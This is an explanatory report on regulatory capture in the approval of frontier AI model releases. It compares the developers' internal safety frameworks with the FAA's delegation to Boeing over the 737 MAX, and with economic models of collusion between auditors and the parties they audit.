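# Regulatory capture in AI model approval, and whether checking internal auditors against outside auditors reduces it

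## Who approves an AI model for release, and what is regulatory capture?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Model approval is the decision that a frontier model is safe enough to release. In medicine and aviation, the law gives a public agency the power to approve products. For frontier models in the United States and Europe, the company that built the model mostly makes the decision, under a safety framework it wrote itself. These frameworks cover severe harms, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and the loss of human control over an AI system.

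Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence shifts its regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests. The idea comes from the study of railways, utilities and other regulated trades. It is relevant to AI because the firms with the most to gain from a release also hold most of the evidence about its dangers. The usual remedy is to have an independent outside auditor check the developer's assessment. Whether that helps depends first on who currently approves releases and what counts as capture.

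### A release decision at OpenAI

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, describes each step in the decision to release a model. It sets two capability thresholds in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and a model with "Critical" capability opens a new route that has no ready precedent.

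Before release, OpenAI's staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, so that the results approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. They compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. The committee can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper study, such as having human experts try to misuse the model. It considers how good the tests were as well as the scores, so the scores alone do not determine its finding.

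If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways harm could occur, the protections against each, the evidence that those protections work, and the risk that remains. The committee judges whether the protections are sufficient and sends a recommendation to the chief executive or a delegate, who makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. A committee of the board of directors can call for reports and review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

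The Safety Advisory Group is therefore an adviser, and a fairly weak one on paper. Management appoints its members and chair for one-year terms. Management can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster", in the framework's wording. Outside testers take part when OpenAI judges that a release warrants it and when suitable testers are available. The board can step in to stop a release, but the procedure does not require its consent beforehand.

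For example, OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had set the threshold, gathered the evidence and applied the threshold itself. A developer's self-assessment can go against its short-term interest, as this one did by calling for stronger safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of computing power.

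The same weeks showed how much the arrangement depends on management's discretion. OpenAI was rewriting the framework while it was assessing Astra, as Constantin reported in August. The 2025 version had promised an update before any model reached the Critical level, but the timing meant that the company was revising its rules with a particular model in view. The Financial Times had also reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Whichever account is right, a team inside a company has only as much protection against reorganisation as the company gives it.

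### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's process is similar, but its board has a smaller role. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 8 July, the company's own experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues check it for gaps and weak methods, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, then approve the report and decide on release and further development. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision afterwards. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors.

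The board and the Trust do have to approve one kind of argument, that going ahead is acceptable partly because competitors' models already create much of the same danger. Risk Reports come out every three to six months rather than with each release, though Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already publicly analysed.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has an unusually broad job. The officer approves releases, interprets the policy, oversees how staff carry it out, proposes changes to it and receives reports of breaches. Anthropic has some checks on the officer. Staff can take a complaint to an executive who does not answer to the officer, complaints about the officer go to a board member, and at least 200 employees see the full Risk Report. However, these checks do not separate the job of approving releases from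 the jobs of interpreting the policy and helping to write it.

Outside review is compulsory only when the report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version omits so much that a reader could not judge its conclusions. The Trust can also request a review and must approve the reviewers. It gained these powers in April 2026, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so on the ordinary timetable their comments arrive after the chief executive and the officer have approved the report. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier.

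Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has published less about who decides. According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff design protections, test them and write an assessment of the remaining risk. For the most dangerous capability levels, they add a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a given use. A model is released once "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. The governance section doesn't name that body, but Google's *Progress Report* (2026) identifies it as Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, which approves model releases. A separate council of senior managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, advises on long-term risks. The Frontier Risk newsletter, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the governance section "thin" and criticised the reliance on internal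 judgement.

Release decisions depend heavily on judgement because test results are often unclear. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective assessment than it would like. Google DeepMind also expects its assessments to involve some subjective analysis. The less clear the evidence is, the more the decision depends on who makes it and what that person stands to lose from a delay.

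All three developers' standards also let them consider what rivals have already released. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another company releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections, as long as OpenAI makes the change public, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival.

A developer can also replace the standard itself. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, says that Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The February 2026 version separated what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company no longer promises to follow those recommendations if other developers do not. Anthropic makes a serious argument that if only the careful developers stop, the least careful ones set the pace.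 But outsiders have no vote on whether that argument is good enough. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust.

### Auditors and evaluators

People in this field use "audit" loosely for different jobs. Engineers build controls, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a weapon. Evaluators give the model tasks and measure what it can do or how it behaves. Auditors check a claim or a control against criteria and report to someone other than the people who made it. For example, an evaluator might test whether a model can break into a secure network, while an auditor would check whether the developer ran the tests it promised, whether the results support its conclusion, and whether the filter was switched on.

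The jobs overlap in practice. Two lawyers, Farley and Lansang (2025), give an invented example in *AI Auditing*. An insurer uses AI to set premiums, and customers in some districts complain. The auditor sends the system a batch of test applications and confirms that those districts pay more, which is an evaluator's work. With access to the insurer's systems, the auditor then traces the fault to out-of-date accident data. So far this is a model audit. But the auditor then adds new controls to the insurer's systems and later returns to check compliance. The auditor is now partly checking its own work, which is the reason for keeping builders and auditors apart.

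An internal auditor is a team employed by the developer that checks whether the developer's safety controls work. Internal audit has been a profession since the 1930s and is standard in listed companies, banks and public bodies. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes its two defining features: it reports directly to the board, and it is meant to have unrestricted access to the company's information. A chief audit executive proposes a plan of work based on the company's main risks, and the board approves it.

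For an AI developer, Gomez and colleagues distinguish three levels of audit:

- At the level of the model, auditors check whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect what the model can really do.
- At the level of the surrounding systems, they check such things as access controls, monitoring and the protection of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.
- At the level of governance, they check whether release gates, safety committees and escalation procedures work as described.

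Findings about the model go out of date fastest, because users keep finding new ways around its protections. Findings about governance last longest and take the fewest resources to obtain.

By this standard, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is not an internal auditor. It is separate from the engineers, but it answers to management and oversees the design and implementation of the framework under which it gives advice. The governance provisions that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published describe several kinds of internal review, but no safety audit team that reports directly to the board.

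An outside auditor is an organisation separate from the developer that assesses its models, controls or claims. Most of the outside organisations that now work on frontier models are, strictly speaking, evaluators. METR tests models for dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research for scheming and deception, and Irregular for skill in cyberattacks. Developers also obtain security certificates from conventional auditors. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside checks extend to governance, or to whether a company follows its own safety framework. The yearly review that Anthropic has promised to commission is closer to an audit, because a third party will check whether the company kept its main procedural commitments. The review will not judge the results, so a developer could pass it by following every step and still release a dangerous model.

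It also matters who the auditor works for. Economists call this party the principal. The auditor reports on the principal's behalf, and the principal can reward or punish it. An internal auditor's principal is the board. An outside auditor may work for a regulator or the public, but it may equally work for the managers whose claims it is checking, in which case being outside the company gives it little independence from them.

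### Four ways to approve a model

The simplest arrangement is the present one, in which the developer approves alone. It puts the decision with the people who know the model best, and it is quick. Governments can add duties without moving the decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, serves as the safety document that California law requires and as the public summary for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI. For details of how OpenAI decides on deployment, the document refers readers to an appendix of the *Preparedness Framework*, the one that gives the final word to the chief executive. (In Europe the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversee severe risks.)

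A state can instead hold the power to approve models and delegate it to the developer's staff. The US Federal Aviation Administration does this with aircraft makers, including Boeing, by authorizing some of their employees to check designs on its behalf. This gives the agency expertise it could not afford to hire. The company still pays the employees who exercise the state's authority.

In a third arrangement, a single public agency decides whether to approve a product, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for new medicines. The manufacturer still pays for and runs most of the trials, but officials with no share in the profits examine the evidence and can refuse approval. The weak points are that the agency depends on the applicant for information and that a company has to win over only one body.

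Private assessors can also grant approval under public supervision. Under European law, private "notified bodies" certify riskier medical devices, and national authorities supervise those bodies. Farley and Lansang propose a similar system for AI, in which professional auditors carry out compulsory audits to set standards under government oversight, as in financial auditing. Anthropic has written that the best long-run solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are adequate. In the shorter run, it would have auditors and standards bodies do some of this on a voluntary basis.

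A developer that hires an outside auditor may still be operating under self-approval. In that case the auditor's report informs the decision, but the developer makes it and may release the model even if the auditor objects. Under supervised private approval, the developer cannot put the model on the market if the assessor refuses to approve it.

### What counts as regulatory capture

The modern theory begins with the economist George Stigler's article "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), by the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson, quotes Stigler's conclusion that "regulation is acquired by the industry" and is run primarily for the industry's benefit. This happens because a rule may be worth a fortune to a few firms and cost each member of the public very little, so the firms have a motive to organise and lobby but the public does not.

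This kind of capture can produce strict rules as well as lax ones, because firms may welcome a strict rule that keeps competitors out. Dickinson expects technology law to entrench large incumbents for that reason. A safety test that costs tens of millions of dollars could protect the public while also protecting the few developers able to pay for it from competition.

Later writers narrowed the idea or made it easier to test. In "Regulatory Capture: A Review" (2006), the economist Ernesto Dal Bó distinguished a broad sense, in which special interests influence any kind of state intervention, from a narrow one, in which regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies meant to control them. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, defines capture as the consistent or repeated direction of regulation, in law or application, away from the public interest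 and towards the industry's, through the intent and action of the industry itself. Under this definition, neither a single bad decision nor an industry's liking for a rule is enough to show capture.

Carpenter and Moss also set a standard of proof for capture, because they thought scholars had been too quick to see it wherever an industry benefited. Anyone alleging capture should give a defensible account, open to challenge, of what the public interest required. The accuser should also show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry sought this shift and acted in a way that could plausibly have caused it.

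The test is hard to meet. For example, according to GovAI, developers' safety frameworks served as a foundation for frontier AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. That is influence, but it does not yet amount to capture. Legislators may have borrowed from the frameworks because nobody else had written anything better, and the resulting laws may be stricter than what would otherwise have passed. To prove capture, a critic would have to identify a provision that the public interest required and show that the companies caused it to be dropped or weakened.

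Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where regulation still does some good but less than it should. Dickinson treats the danger of capture as one reason to pass fewer laws about particular technologies and to rely on courts and general law. That follows if capture is strong, but if it is weak, repealing regulation would remove the protection it still provides.

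One channel for capture is money and careers, including campaign donations, fees, and the prospect of a well-paid job in the industry. An official may know what the public interest requires but have a private reason to do something else. Another channel is information and shared outlook, which can lead to capture without any dishonesty. Dickinson points out that agencies often lack the expertise and resources to regulate new technologies, which is one reason they turn to the industry's experts for guidance. An official who sees only the tests a developer chose to run, and who learned the subject from the developer's staff, may sincerely come to share the developer's view of what is safe. The legal scholar James Kwak, writing in Carpenter and Moss's volume, called this cultural capture. Bans on gifts and on moving between regulator and industry jobs can block the first channel but do little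 about the second, which calls for independent access to the evidence and assessors who do not all think alike.

A company that approves its own model has a conflict of interest, because it earns the revenue from a release and would bear only part of the harm if the model proved dangerous. The conflict exists however honest its staff are, and OpenAI had it even when it placed Astra in its most dangerous category. It becomes regulatory capture in the strict sense only when a public authority relies on the company's approval or defers to it, so that the company's interest influences a decision the authority was supposed to make for the public. A regulator that accepted a developer's framework as proof of safety, without the means to check it, would be in that position. Carpenter and Moss would still ask for evidence that the regulator's reliance had harmed the public and that the developer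 had worked to bring it about.

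## How can control by one approver lead to capture?

Even without bribery, an approver can start to favour the company it is judging. It may depend on that company for evidence, money or its staff's next jobs. It may come to think as the company does, or use tests that the company wrote. If nobody else judges the same product, the approver's leniency can stay hidden until there is an accident. Several of these problems occurred together in the approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, the best-documented recent case.

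For AI, much of the evidence comes from *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with experts on American AI policy. The interviews mostly concern the legislators and officials who write rules for AI, because no US agency was approving frontier models at the time. The same pressures would apply to an official, auditor or company committee that approved models.

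### How an approver comes to favour the developer

An approver that cannot test a product itself depends on what the developer chooses to show it. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that AI companies already exploit this control over information. They cited how little OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4 compared with its earlier models, and companies' silence about their training data. One said developers could also stall when officials made inquiries. Companies also publicise hand-picked examples of responsible use, which make regulation look less necessary.

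Hiring experts solves only part of this problem. Dickinson points out that even a technically skilled official lacks knowledge found mainly inside the firm, such as how users behave, how engineers adjust a system once it is in use, and how managers weigh goals against each other. A regulator could employ excellent machine-learning researchers and still have to ask the developer what went wrong after its last release.

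Money and careers give the approver a private reason to be lenient. Two of the experts mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements in the European Union's AI Act. Another expert recalled that the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, had left for a policy job at Microsoft. Microsoft later became the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. This doesn't prove that the hire led to the extra seat, but it shows why such moves attract suspicion.

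Companies also help to pay for some technical staff in Congress. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that offices with more technical expertise were less likely to pursue the most extreme regulation. This could reflect industry influence, or better-informed staff may simply write more sensible rules. The experts disagreed about how much the movement of staff between government and industry mattered in early 2024. Some expected it to grow once binding rules existed, because a company's survival could then depend on how a single line of law was interpreted. An approver inside the developer is even more exposed to pressure from the company, which already pays the approver's salary.

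An approver can also come to share the developer's outlook. According to the interviewees, some executives dismiss outside experts as out of date and present the people who build AI as the only ones who understand it. An official who accepts this will treat the developer's confidence as evidence of safety. Social standing has a similar effect, as when politicians want to be seen with a famous chief executive. Auditors are exposed to this influence too, because they attend the same conferences as the companies. One AI ethics researcher described talking with a group of people at an academic conference who were all very critical of corporate influence, and learning that a large share of them had been affiliated with Google DeepMind.

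This channel is the hardest to prove, because an official who agrees with a developer may have been persuaded by a good argument. No interviewee thought regulators had come to identify with the AI industry in the way James Kwak described in finance, but many doubted that any targeted measure could prevent such identification.

Whoever writes the tests and thresholds decides much of the outcome before any model is submitted. Companies offer their own practices as the natural starting point for regulation, and interviewees worried that documents such as Anthropic's first scaling policy had set the agenda this way. Companies had also pressed to raise the computing-power threshold above which the EU's AI Act would treat a model as advanced, so that fewer models would count. The former congressional staffer said companies prefer to fight over technical details, and compared this to arguing with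 the military about its own statistics. Wei and colleagues add that industry's proposals aren't always harmful. A developer's test may be the best available, in which case the approver's mistake would be to adopt it without the means to check it.

Dickinson gives an example from privacy law. In 2018 California's legislators rushed through the California Consumer Privacy Act to head off a stricter ballot measure that voters seemed likely to approve. They relied partly on language and guidance from lobbyists and industry insiders, which softened the requirements. When a new agency later took over enforcement, large technology firms commented on its draft rules, funded papers and hired former officials. Dickinson doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith and accepts that the law gave users more rights, so in Carpenter and Moss's terms this would be weak capture at most.

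The other channels are more dangerous when there is no rival judgement. A company will complain at once if an approver wrongly blocks its safe product, but the harm from wrongly passing a dangerous one may not appear for years. If an approver passes ten models, each with an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that none of them does is 0.98^10, or about 82%. The approver will probably have a clean record, and neither the public nor the approver itself will be able to tell good judgement from luck. A separate assessment of the same model could reveal a disagreement before release. If OpenAI had placed Astra one level below Critical, outsiders would have had little evidence to support an objection.

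### How strong is the evidence from AI policy?

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024. Two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former. The rest were with academics, researchers, grantmakers at a foundation, and staff of think tanks and advocacy groups, including four from Europe and Britain. The team did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The lead author showed interviewees a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI.

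| Channel | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding, computing power and jobs | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to technical or social standing | 7 |
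| Media capture | Influence over news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations and the like | 4 |
| Information overload | Swamping officials with material | 1 |

Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, the danger Stigler emphasized, and one of them dismissed it, arguing that billion-dollar training runs keep small firms out anyway.

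The study is more useful as a list of the ways influence works than as a measurement of it. The counts show how many experts thought a channel was important, not how often it changes a decision. The experts were responding to a list the researchers had drawn up, and some were found through referrals, so they may have been repeating stories that circulate in a small field. They also named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Nearly all wanted to prevent harm, but beyond that they had no common standard for telling a captured policy from one they disliked.

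The evidence on the amount of lobbying is firmer. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry hired 85% of them. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for influence in news articles about large AI events. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* reports that they identified 27 patterns of corporate capture, and likens the methods to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News coverage is better evidence that companies try these methods than that they succeed, because journalists can report attempts more easily than they can trace effects.

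American agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule and consider written comments from the public before they issue it. Some scholars fear that well-resourced firms use this step to bury officials in technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this route to capture directly in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They gathered 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten agencies, then removed very short comments, duplicates and mass campaigns, which left 2,664. They used language models to help extract the sources each comment cited, and compared the types of commenter.

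Comments from governments, universities, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length, which suggests that businesses were not overwhelming officials with evidence. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate, while businesses mostly cited websites. The trade associations that often represent businesses cited more legal and government sources, so firms may be leaving the formal case to their associations.

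The team also counted how often commenters cited their own organisation's work. More than half of the commenters did so at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 55% of these citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations. An agency that wants to avoid depending on a few interested sources would therefore have to watch for them outside industry too.

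Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone are a weak means of capture. Their result is evidence against swamping, which came up in only one of Wei's interviews. It is weaker evidence about whether companies withhold information, because a company that withheld its test results would also cite very little. The team could not measure whether the comments changed any rules, because many of the proposals never became rules. They also note that companies have large advantages in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress, where much of their influence does not appear in public comments.

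### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) documents one approval in far more detail. The committee's Democratic staff spent 18 months on it and obtained about 600,000 pages of documents from Boeing, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), airlines and others.

The FAA must certify an aircraft before airlines can fly it. Because its staff is limited, the agency has delegated some of the checking to manufacturers' employees for more than 50 years. A programme it created in 2005 expanded this practice. Boeing called these employees authorized representatives.

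The programme was meant to delegate routine, low-risk items so that the FAA could concentrate on new or safety-critical ones. But by November 2016, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the agency had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans (87%). The programme also depended on someone recognising which items were new or critical, and the people best placed to do so worked for Boeing.

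Boeing was in a hurry to compete with Airbus's new A320neo, so it updated the 737, a design first certified in 1967, to make the 737 MAX. The MAX's larger engines and their position made it less stable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two sensors for measuring its angle to the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could force the nose down when the plane was flying normally.

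In June 2013 Boeing employees discussed how to present MCAS to the FAA. The minutes recorded a concern that if they emphasised it as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it as an addition to the existing Speed Trim system. An authorized representative, whose job was to act for the FAA, agreed to the plan. The committee found no evidence that this person told the FAA. Neither Boeing nor the FAA later classified MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny.

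An AI developer could do something similar by describing a new model as a modest update. Anthropic, for example, decides for itself whether a new model is enough of an advance to need its own risk analysis.

Boeing assumed that pilots would cope if MCAS malfunctioned, and federal guidance assumed that they would respond within four seconds. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". Four authorized representatives knew of this, but the committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA, and the rules did not require Boeing to disclose it. In 2015 a representative asked internally whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor data and whether pilots could handle MCAS activating repeatedly. Boeing did not properly address those concerns,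 and they did not reach the FAA.

In March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the plane's tail at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it delete references to MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

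The FAA certified the plane in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times while the pilots tried to keep the nose up. The plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the same kind of failure brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 six minutes after take-off, killing 157. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did so on 13 March. These regulators did reach a different judgement from the FAA's, but only after both crashes.

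A survey that Boeing ran in November 2016 helps explain the representatives' silence. Of the representatives who answered, 39% said they had felt undue pressure and 29% feared consequences if they reported it. The representatives had the information and the technical skill, and they formally worked for the public, but Boeing controlled their careers.

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that act without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and companies may not interfere with these employees' work. The agency must also check assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates findings on a critical design feature. In February 2024 an expert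 panel set up under the act reported that Boeing's reorganised unit still left room for retaliation against these employees, particularly over salaries and the order of furloughs.

By then another MAX had failed. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines plane soon after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened it for a repair and closed it without them. Unlike MCAS, this was a manufacturing fault rather than a design fault, so the 2020 act's changes to design approval would not have caught it. The board also criticised the FAA's oversight of the factory.

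The FAA has since returned a small part of the delegated work to Boeing. Besides approving designs, the FAA has to certify that each finished aircraft is safe to fly. It stopped letting Boeing do this for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. On 29 September 2025 it began letting Boeing certify some of these planes again, with Boeing's staff and FAA inspectors taking alternate weeks. Because the inspectors still make the same kind of judgement as Boeing's staff, a large difference between their results would be a warning. The arrangement doesn't extend to design approval.

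### Was it capture, or too few staff?

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure staff blamed the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight" on regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss's stricter standard of proof requires evidence of a shift away from the public interest that the industry plausibly caused.

Few would dispute that it was against the public interest to approve software that could crash a plane when one sensor failed. Boeing's effort to obtain lighter scrutiny is also well documented. It is harder to show that Boeing changed what the FAA was willing to accept. The officials who approved the change to the manual didn't know what MCAS had become and, as far as the record shows, weren't doing Boeing a favour. Poor communication between FAA offices left them less informed. Deception and thin oversight therefore explain the MCAS approval about as well as capture does.

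Other decisions fit capture better. FAA managers overruled the agency's technical experts and sided with Boeing on the MAX's rudder cable and the 787's lightning protection. A staff shortage can explain why an agency delegates work, but not why managers reject the findings of experts they already employ. In a draft survey from February 2020, 56% of staff in the FAA's certification service also said that outside influence on the agency was too strong and affected safety. However, the survey of opinions is weaker evidence than the decisions themselves, and neither the cable nor the lightning protection caused the two MAX crashes.

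The most likely explanation is that Boeing had captured part of the FAA's management, and that the MCAS failure also required a staff shortage and a company willing to hide information. Each problem needs its own remedy. More inspectors would ease the shortage but would not stop a manager from overruling them. A duty to disclose would have revealed the ten-second test, but this would have helped only if someone at the FAA had the time and independence to act on it.

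### Favouring established firms without capture

Some decisions that look like capture have an innocent explanation. Daniel Carpenter's "Protection without Capture" (2004) shows this with a mathematical model of how a regulator approves new products, applied to medicines. The modeled regulator learns about a drug as results come in. Approval is hard to undo, so the regulator keeps weighing the value of more evidence against the political damage of making patients wait. It approves the drug once waiting is no longer worthwhile.

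Suppose, for example, that another month of trials would prevent errors that would do the regulator 6 units of harm. If no treatment exists and patients' groups are protesting, a month's delay might do it 10 units of harm, so it approves the drug now. A year later, another company applies with a similar drug. Patients already have a treatment, so a month's delay would do the regulator only 2 units of harm, and it asks for more trials. The first company got quicker approval than its competitor, although the regulator took nothing from either.

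Carpenter found that early entrants can keep this advantage even when the later drug is known to be better, and that the process can favour larger, older producers. The companies in the model are not organised to lobby, and the political pressure comes from patients.

An AI regulator could easily produce the same pattern. It might quickly approve the first model that finds software flaws for hospitals, because hospitals are under attack, and take longer over a similar model from a newcomer. It might also need less time for a developer whose earlier models it had already examined. A critic who saw only the approval times could mistake both for favouritism. To tell the difference, an investigator would need records of what the regulator knew and why it acted, such as those the House committee obtained from the FAA. Carpenter's model does not explain some of what the FAA records show, especially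 that managers overruled their experts.

### The case against a single AI regulator

If dependence on one approver is the problem, making a government agency the sole approver may only shift the problem to that agency. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a central AI regulator would be an especially attractive target for capture. Its officials would find it hard not to defer to the companies' expertise in a complicated technical field.

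Ball is more worried about lobbying by groups outside the AI industry. AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers, financial firms and media companies, which include some of the strongest interest groups in American politics. A general-purpose regulator would give all of them one place to press for rules that slow AI down. They might ask for a rule that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with a professional's work. Carpenter and Moss would not call this capture, because the pressure would come from outside the regulated industry, but it could pull the agency away from the public interest just as effectively. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly.

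Agencies are also slow to adopt new technology, and Congress may fail to fund even work that both parties support. Ball cites the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls on AI chips with outdated computer systems and too little money. Such shortages can lead an agency to rely on the company it regulates, as with the FAA and Boeing.

Ball proposes that the government license several private bodies to certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would gain protection from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. The bodies would compete, so none would have a monopoly on regulation. Ball concedes that interest groups would pressure any system and that competition is an imperfect answer.

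The argument about deference is strong, and the 737 MAX supports it. But the MAX is also evidence against relying on private assessors, because the people who first failed to pass on the warnings were private employees using public authority. Pressure from rival interest groups could do some good, since a hospital association or a union might challenge evidence that a developer would rather leave alone. Competition between certifiers does not by itself provide a second judgement, because if each developer picks one certifier, every model still has a single approver and nobody else examines the same evidence.

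## In theory, when does a second auditor stop the first from colluding?

The alternative to a single approver is to have two auditors examine the same model and compare their reports. Economists have studied this arrangement for decades, mostly in tax inspection, regulated utilities and company accounts. Their main concern is collusion, which is an open or tacit agreement between an auditor and the audited party to report something false or incomplete. They found that a second auditor can prevent collusion even when both auditors would take a bribe, but only under fairly demanding conditions.

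### Why a lone supervisor shares the gain

Jean Tirole's "Hierarchies and Bureaucracies" (1986) introduced the basic chain of three people. A principal owns something but lacks the time or knowledge to run it. An agent runs it and knows something the principal does not. A supervisor can find out what the agent knows and reports to the principal.

Suppose a city hires a contractor to build a bridge. The job costs an efficient contractor 90 and an inefficient one 100. The city can't tell which kind it has hired, so it has to offer 100 to be sure of getting a bridge, and an efficient contractor keeps the extra 10 as profit. Economists call this profit an information rent, because the contractor earns it only by keeping its true cost secret.

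Now the city sends a supervisor, who finds proof that the true cost is 90. If the supervisor reports it, the contractor loses the 10. The contractor will therefore pay the supervisor up to 10 to report finding nothing, and both gain at the city's expense. The city could outbid the contractor by promising the supervisor 10 for the proof, but then the reward would equal the saving.

In practice a bribe is usually worth less to the person who takes it than to the person who pays it, because secret payments are awkward to arrange. *A Three-Tier Agency Model with Collusive Auditing* (Suzuki, 2011) includes this loss in a simple version of Tirole's model. If a bribe of 10 is worth only 6 to the supervisor, the city can buy an honest report for 6 and keep 4. Anything that makes bribes harder to arrange, such as a waiting period before an auditor can take a job with the audited firm, therefore reduces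 what the city must pay for an honest report, even if the auditor is as greedy as before.

For an AI developer, the agent would be the managers who want to release a model. The hidden fact might be that the model gave useful help with a biological weapon during a test, and the gain would be the profit from releasing on schedule. The bribe could be a promise of next year's audit contract instead of cash.

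### Sending an honest outside auditor at random

*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) models a company's shareholders as the principal and its manager as the agent. The shareholders can use an internal auditor, who costs them nothing extra but may collude with the manager, and an external auditor, who costs money but never colludes. The paper shows that the shareholders' best contract may have them rely on the internal auditor and send the external one at random.

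Occasional external audits can be enough to deter collusion. Suppose the manager can offer the internal auditor a bribe of 10, and an external audit costs 4. If the external auditor comes one time in four, the average cost is only 1. An internal auditor who takes the bribe then has a 25% chance of exposure, so any penalty above 40 outweighs the bribe on average. A field experiment in Gujarat, India, later used a similar idea in its backchecks, which are unannounced repeat measurements by another body.

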